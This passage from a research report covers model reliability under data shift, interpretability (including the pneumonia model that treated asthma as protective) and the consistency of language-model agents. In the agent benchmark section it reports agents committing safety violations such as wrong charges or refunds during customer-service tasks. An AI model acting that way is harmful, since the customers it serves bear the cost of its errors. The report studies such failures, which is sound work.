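The weights θ₁ and θ₂ determine how heavily each kind of change is penalized. For the loan model, an irregular earner who claims a steady income changes an input, while a larger share of irregular earners changes how much each case counts (reweighting). If θ₁ is infinite, only reweighting is possible, and the measure reduces to an earlier one by Namkoong, Ma and Glynn.

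The choice of weights affects which model looks best. Liu compared neural networks that predict people's incomes. One was trained to withstand altered inputs and another to withstand changes in the mix of people, and neither was stable under the other kind of change. The search also shows which inputs the model is most sensitive to. An ordinary network was especially sensitive to whether a person was recorded as American Indian. When the researchers trained it to withstand changes to that input, its accuracy for the racial group with the worst results rose significantly.

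### Who chooses the scenarios

All these methods require people to choose which variables may change, how large the change may be or how much loss is unacceptable, and how to define the outcome. Thams and colleagues warn that a good worst-case result can create false confidence if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes. The loan model's comfortable margin for changes in the income mix is an example of such a result.

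A developer who wants the model approved has a reason to choose mild scenarios, so it helps if someone else chooses them before seeing any results. Subbaswamy and colleagues have reviewers such as the US Food and Drug Administration in mind. The reviewer also needs to know the field. A statistician can calculate that a default rate of 8.1% among steady earners would breach the limit, but only someone who knows the loan market can judge whether 10% unemployment could push the rate that high. If the bank has no records from such a downturn, that judgment remains an assumption.

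Passing an unrealistic worst-case test is still useful, because milder shifts of the same kind can do no more harm. If the model fails, the tester has to judge whether the scenario could happen. Finding the smallest harmful shift makes that judgment easier, since the bank can compare a specific figure, such as 40% irregular earners, with its own history and plans.

Much of the 2025 and 2026 work moves away from assuming a particular kind of shift in advance. Liu argues that developers should find out how a model fails before choosing a method to make it more robust. The recent sepsis studies take a similar approach with real patients, testing the model at each site, under several definitions and before clinicians act. They required hundreds of thousands of hospital encounters, a volume of data that few lenders or small hospitals could match, and each covered two years at most. The formal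 methods need only the data a developer already has, but they have been tested much less against later outcomes.

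## What interpretability contributes to trust in a model

Stress tests cover only the scenarios that somebody chose, and interpretability may offer some protection against the others. If a loan officer can see that a model relies on the branch code, the officer can object before the branch's customers change, even if nobody has tested for such a change.

### Readable models and post hoc explanations

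Some models are readable by design. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls this property transparency. The loan model is transparent because it consists of only two default rates. A large neural network has millions of parameters with no obvious individual meaning, so people rely on explanations of its outputs produced after the fact, which the paper calls post hoc interpretability.

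Lipton divides transparency into three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is *algorithmically transparent* if people understand its training procedure, for example because they can prove that the procedure always reaches a unique solution. A linear model with thousands of inputs is algorithmically transparent but not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow.

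Even a simple weight in a linear model can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who sees a positive weight may suspect an error when the model is only using vaccination as a sign of frailty.

One post hoc method, *feature attribution*, scores each input's contribution to an output, often shown as a heat map over an image. Other post hoc methods fit a simple model around a single case or find similar training examples. Lipton warns that a heat map describes the model at only one point, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

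Both kinds of interpretability could make performance more stable by letting people notice and correct a model's reliance on an unreliable feature. In the earlier example where every irregular earner borrowed from the north branch, a model based on income and a model based on branch had identical test scores, but anyone who reads the two models can tell them apart. This helps only if the explanation is accurate, the reader knows enough about lending to distrust branch codes, and someone is able to change the model.

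### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project team nevertheless judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

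The reason was a rule in another, less accurate model made up of readable rules. The rule predicted a lower risk of dying for pneumonia patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home without the treatment that had made the prediction true. A test on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

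The team knew how to fix the neural network's handling of asthma, for example by removing asthma as an input, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used a *generalized additive model* with pairwise interactions, which has the form

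log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. The pneumonia model has 56 such terms, few enough for a doctor to look at all of them. The researchers also built a model that predicts whether patients will return to the hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
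|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with interactions | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Making the model readable barely reduced its accuracy here. The comparison leaves out the original neural network, but that network had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so the additive model came close to it.

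The new model also rated asthma as protective. Because the model adds its terms together, an expert can delete or redraw any one of them. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, which means a 10% risk of death, and the asthma term is −0.5. The model then predicts 1 ÷ (1 + e^2.7), or about 6%. Deleting the asthma term brings the prediction back to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 raises it to 15%. No one can tell from the records which figure is right, because few patients with asthma went without intensive care. As with the bank's rejected applicants, the correction depends on outside judgment. The correction would probably also lower the model's score on held-out patients, because asthma does predict survival among them.

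The curves revealed other problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients received care earlier. Heart rate was recorded as zero, meaning "normal or not measured", for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A hospital that entered true heart rates would therefore give the model values absent from its training data.

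The abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the 1990s neural network had probably learned the misleading patterns for chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody noticed at the time, because the rule-based model had no rules about them. A readable model shows only the patterns it has learned, so it can miss patterns learned by an opaque model trained on the same data.

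Readers can also miss or misjudge what they see. Doctors noticed the asthma term because they already knew asthma is dangerous. The model also shows a small jump in risk at age 67, which Caruana and colleagues suggest may reflect retirement, though they cannot rule out overfitting. They warn against interpreting the curves as causal, since adding or removing one input changes the curves for others. Size also makes a model harder to interpret. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and instead of examining all of them, the researchers showed the six most important for each of three patients.

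The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a dangerous fault that ordinary testing misses. We do not know how long the repaired model would have kept its performance, because nobody tested it on patients treated according to its predictions.

### What people mean by trusting a model

People often say that they need interpretability to trust a model. Lipton points out that "trust" has several meanings here:

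- *Confidence in performance.* If this is all that trust means, an accurate enough model deserves it and interpretability adds nothing.
- *Feeling at ease.* People may be more comfortable with a model they understand, even if the understanding has no practical use.
- *Confidence under real conditions.* The model will do well on the real goal and in real situations, where these differ from training.
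- *Willingness to give up control.* This depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If it fails on applications that any loan officer would judge correctly, the bank has a reason to keep the officer.

The 1990s neural network earned trust in the first sense, through its test results, but not in the third. A feeling of ease is no reason to rely on a model, and a plausible but wrong explanation can produce that feeling as easily as a correct one. Lipton compares such explanations to admissions decisions that people justify by an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason is race or gender.

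### The argument that reliability is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify trust. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, say it is. They write about computer simulations but expect much of their argument to apply to other uses of computers. A simulation has far too many steps for anyone to check, so nobody could be justified in believing its results if that required checking every step.

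Their alternative, *computational reliabilism*, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this view, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. An unreliable machine can make a good cup by luck, but a reliable one that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow.

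Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, expect users to have reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. They name four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine and add an argument against explanations. If a second algorithm produces a heat map meant to show how an opaque model reached a diagnosis, the doctor has no reason to believe the map is accurate unless that algorithm is transparent too. It usually isn't, so the doctor has the same problem with the second algorithm as with the first. In *Response to our reviewers*, they say that their list of reliability indicators is open-ended and could include measures of a model's uncertainty.

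This argument has little force against models that are readable by design. The pneumonia model consists of 56 terms that people can read directly, so no second algorithm is needed to explain it. The argument is stronger against post hoc explanations, but it applies a stricter standard to the explainer than to the model. If a good track record can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic model, it can also justify trust in an opaque explainer. Researchers can measure an explainer's track record by planting known faults in models and checking whether its explanations reveal them.

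Durán and Jongsma consider a reliable diagnosis necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor's actions. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear". They discuss the difference between being justified in believing a diagnosis and being justified in acting on it.

The main weakness of reliabilism for a model that has to last is that it depends on situations being similar. Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. A loan model's record from good years is relevant to a recession only if the two are similar in the ways that matter, and we cannot tell that from the record alone. The pneumonia network had a good record on patients under existing care but none on patients it would have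 sent home.

### The argument that trust requires knowledge

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, holds that a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Knowledge takes more than justified true belief. Someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock when it is 8:14 has a true belief and a good reason for it, but does not know the time. Likewise, if one company runs 80% of a city's buses, a court cannot know from that figure alone that one of its buses caused a crash. Vandenburgh sees the same defect in a Covid-19 model that relies on the space above a patient's shoulders, even when its diagnosis is correct.

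The missing element is *safety*. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby situations in which the person would still hold it. The belief based on the clock is unsafe because a minute later the clock would still show 8:14. Similarly, a model's output is safe if it is correct in every nearby situation in which the model would produce it.

Which situations count as nearby depends on where the model is used. Vandenburgh imagines a model that mistakes SARS for Covid-19. Where SARS is rare, its Covid-19 diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. A model therefore has to withstand only the shifts that are likely where it is deployed.

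The features a model uses also matter for safety. A model that recognizes gulls by the water behind them would label a warbler near water as a gull. It could still be accurate for years if most gulls in its photographs are near water and most warblers are not.

Vandenburgh concedes that an explanation is only provisional evidence of a problem. Take a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant input y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

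z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. When both inputs are 1, an accurate explanation would list y as a factor. But z is 0 whenever x is 0, and at least 1 whenever x is 1, so the model is always right. A reviewer who rejected it for using an irrelevant feature would be rejecting a perfect model.

One of Vandenburgh's arguments against reliabilism is weak. It relies on a loan model that predicts that everyone will repay and is right 92% of the time, because 92% of borrowers do repay. A reliabilist can answer that accuracy is the wrong measure of reliability here. The model's AUC is 0.5, which means it is no better than chance at separating defaulters from other borrowers.

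The knowledge account has a more serious problem with predictions of risk. When a model estimates a borrower's risk of default at 20%, the borrower could easily repay or default, so the bank cannot know which will happen. Taken literally, the safety condition would make every credit score untrustworthy. It works better if the belief is about a rate, such as "about 20% of these borrowers default". That belief is safe if the rate would stay near 20% under any conditions the bank is likely to meet, which is close to the stability requirement at the start of this report.

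On this reading, the two positions are similar. A reliabilist can include likely future conditions among the "similar situations", and Vandenburgh ignores unlikely ones. But if the birds never moved, only the reliabilist would trust the gull model. A bank that plans to use a model for years cannot be sure which correlations will last, but it can look for evidence in the features the model uses before it makes any loans. A reliabilist should want this evidence too, since expert knowledge is one of Durán and Formanek's four sources and an expert can judge only the features that are visible.

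### How stable explanations are

An explanation is poor evidence if it changes whenever the data change slightly. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested for such changes on 25 public datasets. For prediction tasks, they examined 14 ways of ranking features by importance, some built into simple models such as decision trees and others applied after training. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data 100 times and compared the rankings across the splits.

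One of their measures is *average overlap*. For two rankings A and B, it is

AO = (1 ÷ k) × Σ |A_d ∩ B_d| ÷ d, summed over d = 1 to k

where A_d and B_d are the top d features in each ranking. Suppose one split ranks income, debt and age in that order, and another ranks debt, income and age. The top ones differ, the top twos contain the same features and so do the top threes, so the average overlap is (0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67.

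The rankings were often unstable, and notably less stable than the models' predictions. On one genetic dataset, a method that shuffles each feature and measures the loss of accuracy in a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. The methods also disagreed with one another on the same data.

Gan and colleagues found a significant relationship between a model's accuracy and the stability of its explanations in only two datasets, and in one of these it arose because some neural networks scored close to zero on both. Simple models, which people usually recommend for their readability, did not consistently have more stable explanations.

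An explanation can be correct even if its ranking is unstable. If income type and branch always match up in the bank's records, one training run may rely on income type and another on branch, which changes the explanation completely but leaves every prediction the same. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, and the changing explanation is a useful warning of it. However, a method that always ranked the first column highest would be perfectly stable but useless. Gan and colleagues treat stability as a precondition for reliable explanations, not as proof of reliability.

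In *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*, Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck examine how much feature rankings from SHAP, a popular attribution method, change when the data change slightly. They conclude that predictive performance alone does not make a credit model reliable.

*Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models* (Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2018) tested whether interpretable models stay the same when the selection of data varies. The study used ten datasets of 208 to 581,012 cases and trained 50 models for each combination of dataset, model type and data preparation method. Linear models were the most consistent in which features they used, and decision trees were among the least. The ranking by accuracy was roughly the reverse. More consistent models also tended to overfit less.

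The variation among decision trees is striking because any two models in each round of ten shared eight ninths of their training data. The consistency of linear models is less impressive than it looks, because Guidotti and Ruggieri counted a feature as used if its weight was not zero. Ridge regression, one of their linear methods, gives nearly every feature some weight, so two ridge models can "use" the same features while weighting them very differently.

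Guidotti and Ruggieri's study does not show whether readable models withstand the kind of selection bias that affected the bank's records, although they present it as a test of selection bias. They varied the data by random sampling and rebalancing the outcomes, whereas the bank's staff rejected applicants for reasons that the records omit. They also measured whether the model kept the same form, not whether it stayed accurate on the people left out.

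Explanations can also go out of date. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a set of card transactions and followed it through four later periods. In each period, the distributions of more than half of the 376 features had changed, but tests found no sign of concept drift. To check an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five features it ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. Explanations made for the old detector still captured much of what drove a retrained detector's scores, but they were consistently less accurate than new explanations. The gap did not widen over time.

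A bank that retrains its model needs to produce new explanations. Short explanations may also leave out most of what influences a model's output. In Ozechi's detector, the top five features accounted for only about 18% of total importance.

### Whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested post hoc explanation methods on models with planted faults. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a shortcut to every image in one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as sound only if the figure was below 10%.

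They then compared heat maps with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut. On the similarity scale they used, 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar. The scores below are for hand X-rays with the hospital tag.

| Attribution method | Model that relies on the tag | Sound model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
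| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also when the model ignored it, so a bright spot on the tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably handled the blurred background.

An engineer who does not suspect a shortcut may look only at images without one. On these images, three of the four methods produced fairly different maps for the flawed and sound models, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. Guided backpropagation, the best method at finding a known tag, produced much more similar maps, with a similarity of 0.75. The engineer cannot make this comparison, though, because they have only one model and no sound version of it.

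Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. When people saw no explanation, the median rating for a flawed model was 4. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, each of three types of explanation lowered it to 3, making them more hesitant but not enough to reject the model. One type also lowered the rating of a sound model to 3.

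Among people who had been warned, only those using a concept-based method rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag", so the user has to know what to look for.

The study covers only image models and a selection of methods, and its conclusion is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown and argues that some post hoc methods may be effective. Even so, the results support part of Durán and Jongsma's doubts. Post hoc explanations do not have a track record that justifies relying on them alone.

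Explanations are more useful for suggesting further tests. Vandenburgh notes that DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to decide which features of the Covid-19 X-rays to swap. The swaps were contrastive tests, which do not depend on the explanation being right.

### How long readable and opaque models keep their performance

Two studies described earlier allow a rough comparison of how well readable and opaque models hold up over time, and their results conflict. If interpretability itself made performance more stable, the readable models should degrade more slowly. On one of the datasets used by Vela and colleagues, a linear regression stayed accurate while a neural network declined. In the veterans' hospitals, however, the regression models' predicted risks drifted further from the actual rates than the predictions of a random forest and a neural network did.

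Few studies from 2025 and 2026 directly compare interpretable models with opaque ones. The closest compare opaque models with one another or examine how stable a model's weights are. *Drift Happens* (2026) compares neural network designs on three long-running datasets. The features that made a model most accurate within its training period were the first to lose their value after it. Networks that kept a fixed, previously trained component were less accurate at first, but their accuracy declined more steadily. These networks are no easier to interpret than the others, so a model can gain stability by using coarser features without becoming more interpretable.

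Steady weights are not enough to justify trust in a model either. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) presents ADAPT, a method for making clinical models last longer, and compares it with alternatives over up to eight years. The influence of the ten most important features varied least from year to year in Maximin, a very cautious method, with an average standard deviation of 0.044, compared with 0.086 for ADAPT. Maximin's performance also declined the least over eight years when tested on another health system's patients, by 1.77%. But Maximin kept its weights steady partly by shrinking them, which discarded useful information, and its worst-case AUC of 0.731 was the lowest of the methods compared.

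An interpretable model may stop being useful sooner if the people it scores can understand it too. Lipton gives the example of American credit scores, which FICO bases on logistic regression partly because it is interpretable. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same. This raises their score without making them better able to repay, and the ratio becomes a worse predictor of repayment as more people do it.

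### Finding and repairing faults

The loan model is as readable as a model can be, yet a reader would catch only some of its possible failures.

| Failure | What the reader sees | Can the reader catch it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses branch as a shortcut for income | 20% for the north branch, 5% for the south | Yes, if the reader knows that a branch's customers can change |
| Staff stop screening irregular earners by hand | 20% for irregular incomes | Only if the reader knows about the screening |
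| Applicants start to report their own type of income | 5% for steady incomes, 20% for irregular ones | Only if the reader knows that the form will change |
| A recession doubles default rates | 5% for steady incomes, 20% for irregular ones | No, though a reader may ask which years the data cover |

The model itself looks wrong only in the first row. In the others, its numbers are correct for the records, but the records will no longer match the borrowers. To see this, the reader needs to know how the bank collected the data and what it plans to change. Similarly, the asthma rule in the pneumonia case made sense only to people who knew that patients with asthma went to intensive care.

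Interpretability is more dependable after something has gone wrong. In the earlier case, steady earners begin to default more often. Because the model has a separate number for each group, the bank can compare each number with recent outcomes and see that only the one for steady earners is wrong. Changing it to 10% makes the average prediction correct again.

The cause of a drop in performance is harder to find when a model has hundreds of inputs, and some tools are designed to help. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) introduces TRIPODD, which looks for changes that affect a model's performance and identifies the features responsible. A bank that knows the problem lies in one region or season can focus its search there, but it still has to find out why those borrowers changed.

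The bank has to test an edited model again, just as it would a retrained one. When inputs are correlated, correcting one term can make another wrong, because the two terms had shared an effect. The corrected rate of 10% is also an estimate from recent loans, and the bank cannot tell from reading it how long the rate will hold.

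## Consistency and robustness of language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search or a database. Unlike the loan model, which always returns the same risk for the same application, an agent may give different results when it repeats a task. Suppose the bank has an agent read applicants' bank statements and record each income as steady or irregular. For a freelancer with one regular client, it records "irregular" on some runs and "steady" on others. The loan model then predicts a risk of 20% if the income is recorded as irregular and 5% if it is recorded as steady. If the bank refuses anyone above 10%, whether the freelancer gets the loan depends on chance.

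### Why results differ between runs

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the *temperature* parameter to zero makes the software pick the most probable token, which removes most but not all of the randomness. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and every later step builds on that choice. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, cites research that traces part of the variation between supposedly identical runs to this effect.

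The result can also depend on how someone words the request, and on tools and data formats that other companies change without notice. The provider may alter the model or its servers without any action by the bank. The result can therefore change even when the borrowers have not.

### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these kinds of instability separately from accuracy. They argue that the classical engineering definition of reliability, which is close to NIST's, does not yet fit agents, because an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way and nobody can list all the requests it will receive. They instead use consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four dimensions that recur in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

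The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

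In other runs, the researchers reworded each task five ways, made tools fail, and changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for rule violations. The last column below gives the range of scores on the team's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Higher scores are better on every measure.

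| Dimension | Measure | Calculation | Range, 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | 1 − average divergence between two runs' shares of each type of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | 1 − average share of steps to add, delete or replace to turn one run into another | 0.58–0.78 |
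| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed formats and tool interfaces | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Wording | The same ratio with reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
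| | Discrimination | AUC of stated confidence for telling successes from failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score of stated confidence | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation in tasks that have one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier measure. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a high average.

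### An agent that is right four times out of five

Suppose each run of the bank's agent records a certain applicant's income correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the other runs. Over five runs:

At least one is right: 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997

All five are right: 0.8⁵ = 0.33

Outcome consistency, if four of the five are right: (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36

Evaluators call the first figure pass@5 and the second pass^5. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can test five versions of a piece of code and keep one that works. The bank cannot tell which answer is correct, so the 99.97% pass@5 figure is of no use to it.

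A task with one success in five also scores 0.36, because consistent failure raises the score as much as consistent success. On the tracker, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of an agent with 79.1% accuracy. Five runs also overstate an agent's consistency. If its true success rate on every task is 0.8, all five runs will succeed on some tasks by chance, and its average score will be about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

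According to Princeton, the formula in an earlier version of the paper gave zero to every task with mixed results. Readers spotted the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

### What the tests found

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months the models span, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools, and barely on GAIA, where it searches the open web. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the newest models, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

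Consistency remained weak, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

Most agents showed high *robustness* to tool failures and changed formats. The fault test was milder than its nominal 20% failure rate suggests, because the test software retried failed calls before passing an error to the agent. Agents were less robust to rewording. Most recent models lost little accuracy on reworded τ-bench tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to a different search.

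*Predictability* improved in calibration, with recent models' stated confidence closer to their actual success rate. This was especially true of Claude models, although agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. If the bank's agent reported 80% confidence for every applicant and was right about 80% of them, it would be perfectly calibrated, but staff would not know which entries to correct.

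*Safety* violations became rarer, and the most common were wrong charges or refunds. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. Yet ten of the 15 agents on the tracker score 0.50 or less for harm, which means that in tasks where these agents committed violations, the worst one averaged medium severity or higher.

### How far the results can be trusted

The two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents perform, and each of the 26 tasks on τ-bench makes up almost 4% of the score. The researchers also used only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory, for each benchmark. A different scaffold can greatly change the results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and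 summarized long sessions.

The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and language models' judgments also vary. When *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the same comparisons three times, all three runs picked the same winner in only 76.3% of cases. That study used a different task and judge, but its result is a reason to check GPT-4o's verdicts against human ones.

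Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice and weighting of measures are subjective. These decisions affect the main finding, because the overall score leaves little room for improvement. The agent with 16.7% accuracy already scores 0.69, and robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, is at least 0.84 for every agent. A slow rise in this score is therefore hard to compare with a fast rise in accuracy. The low scores for outcome consistency and discrimination are stronger evidence of a problem than the flat overall trend.

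### Whether capable agents need separate reliability measures

One objection to the project is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence. The researchers agree that this holds for a perfectly accurate agent but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and developers keep writing harder benchmarks. They add that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

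The tracker's figures support the objection more than this reply suggests. Across the 15 agents, accuracy correlates with overall reliability at about 0.92, mostly because of the Brier measure, which is easier to do well on when nearly every attempt succeeds. Accuracy correlates less strongly with consistency (about 0.54) and robustness (about 0.31), so these two measures add information beyond accuracy.

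High accuracy also guarantees a minimum outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds in a share *a* of all its runs scores at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. At 80%, one agent may handle every salaried applicant correctly and every freelancer wrongly, for a score of 1, while another has a 20% chance of error on every applicant and scores 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first, because its owner can find the weak spot and add a safeguard. That is right if the bank knows about the problem with freelancers and sends them to its staff. If it doesn't, the same people get the wrong result every time. Random errors are easier to reduce without knowing where they occur. Taking the majority answer of five independent runs would raise the second agent's accuracy from 80% to 94%, at five times the cost.

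Even an agent with 99% accuracy on a benchmark may do badly under new conditions, such as when a customer phrases a request differently. How much this matters depends on whether a person reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers check their suggestions, whereas nobody catches the errors of an agent that issues refunds on its own.

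### Run-to-run variation in newer tests

Studies from later in 2026 also found that outcomes change between identical runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) repeated 50 tasks with several models. Results varied on 18% of the tasks for GPT-Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and on 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet. In a larger set of 87 tasks, 24 were completed at least once, but only 12 were completed every time.

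An average score can hide nearly all of an agent's inconsistency between runs. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested ten models on 28 particle-physics software tasks, five times each. A model's average score typically varied by only about 0.013 between runs because gains on some tasks offset losses on others, yet 49 of the 280 model-task combinations switched between pass and fail. The researchers ran these models on their own machines, so changes by an outside provider cannot explain the switches.

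Some variation between runs is harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 agent runs and found that fewer than 5% of final answers matched word for word, even when the agent had used the same tools in the same order. Differences in which tools the agent chose predicted errors, but differences in the details it gave those tools, such as the phrasing of a search, did not. Where the choice of tools was most consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. A bank could treat inconsistent tool choice as a warning sign without knowing the right answers, but easy tasks may simply produce both consistent choices and correct results. This check would also miss an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

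### When the provider changes the service

A bank that uses a model over the internet also depends on the provider's servers and settings. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults that had made its Claude models worse for some users since early August. One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. An affected user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bad answers were concentrated among certain users. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

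The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a bug in the compiler (software that prepares code to run on particular chips), sometimes discarded the most probable token. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Detecting small faults requires many test tasks. Suppose a model normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, and a fault that ruins 0.8% of requests lowers its success rate to 79.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 62,000 independent tasks before the change and as many after it. Detecting a drop of three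 percentage points would take about 2,900 tasks each time.

Some changes are deliberate. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three of the company's own changes:

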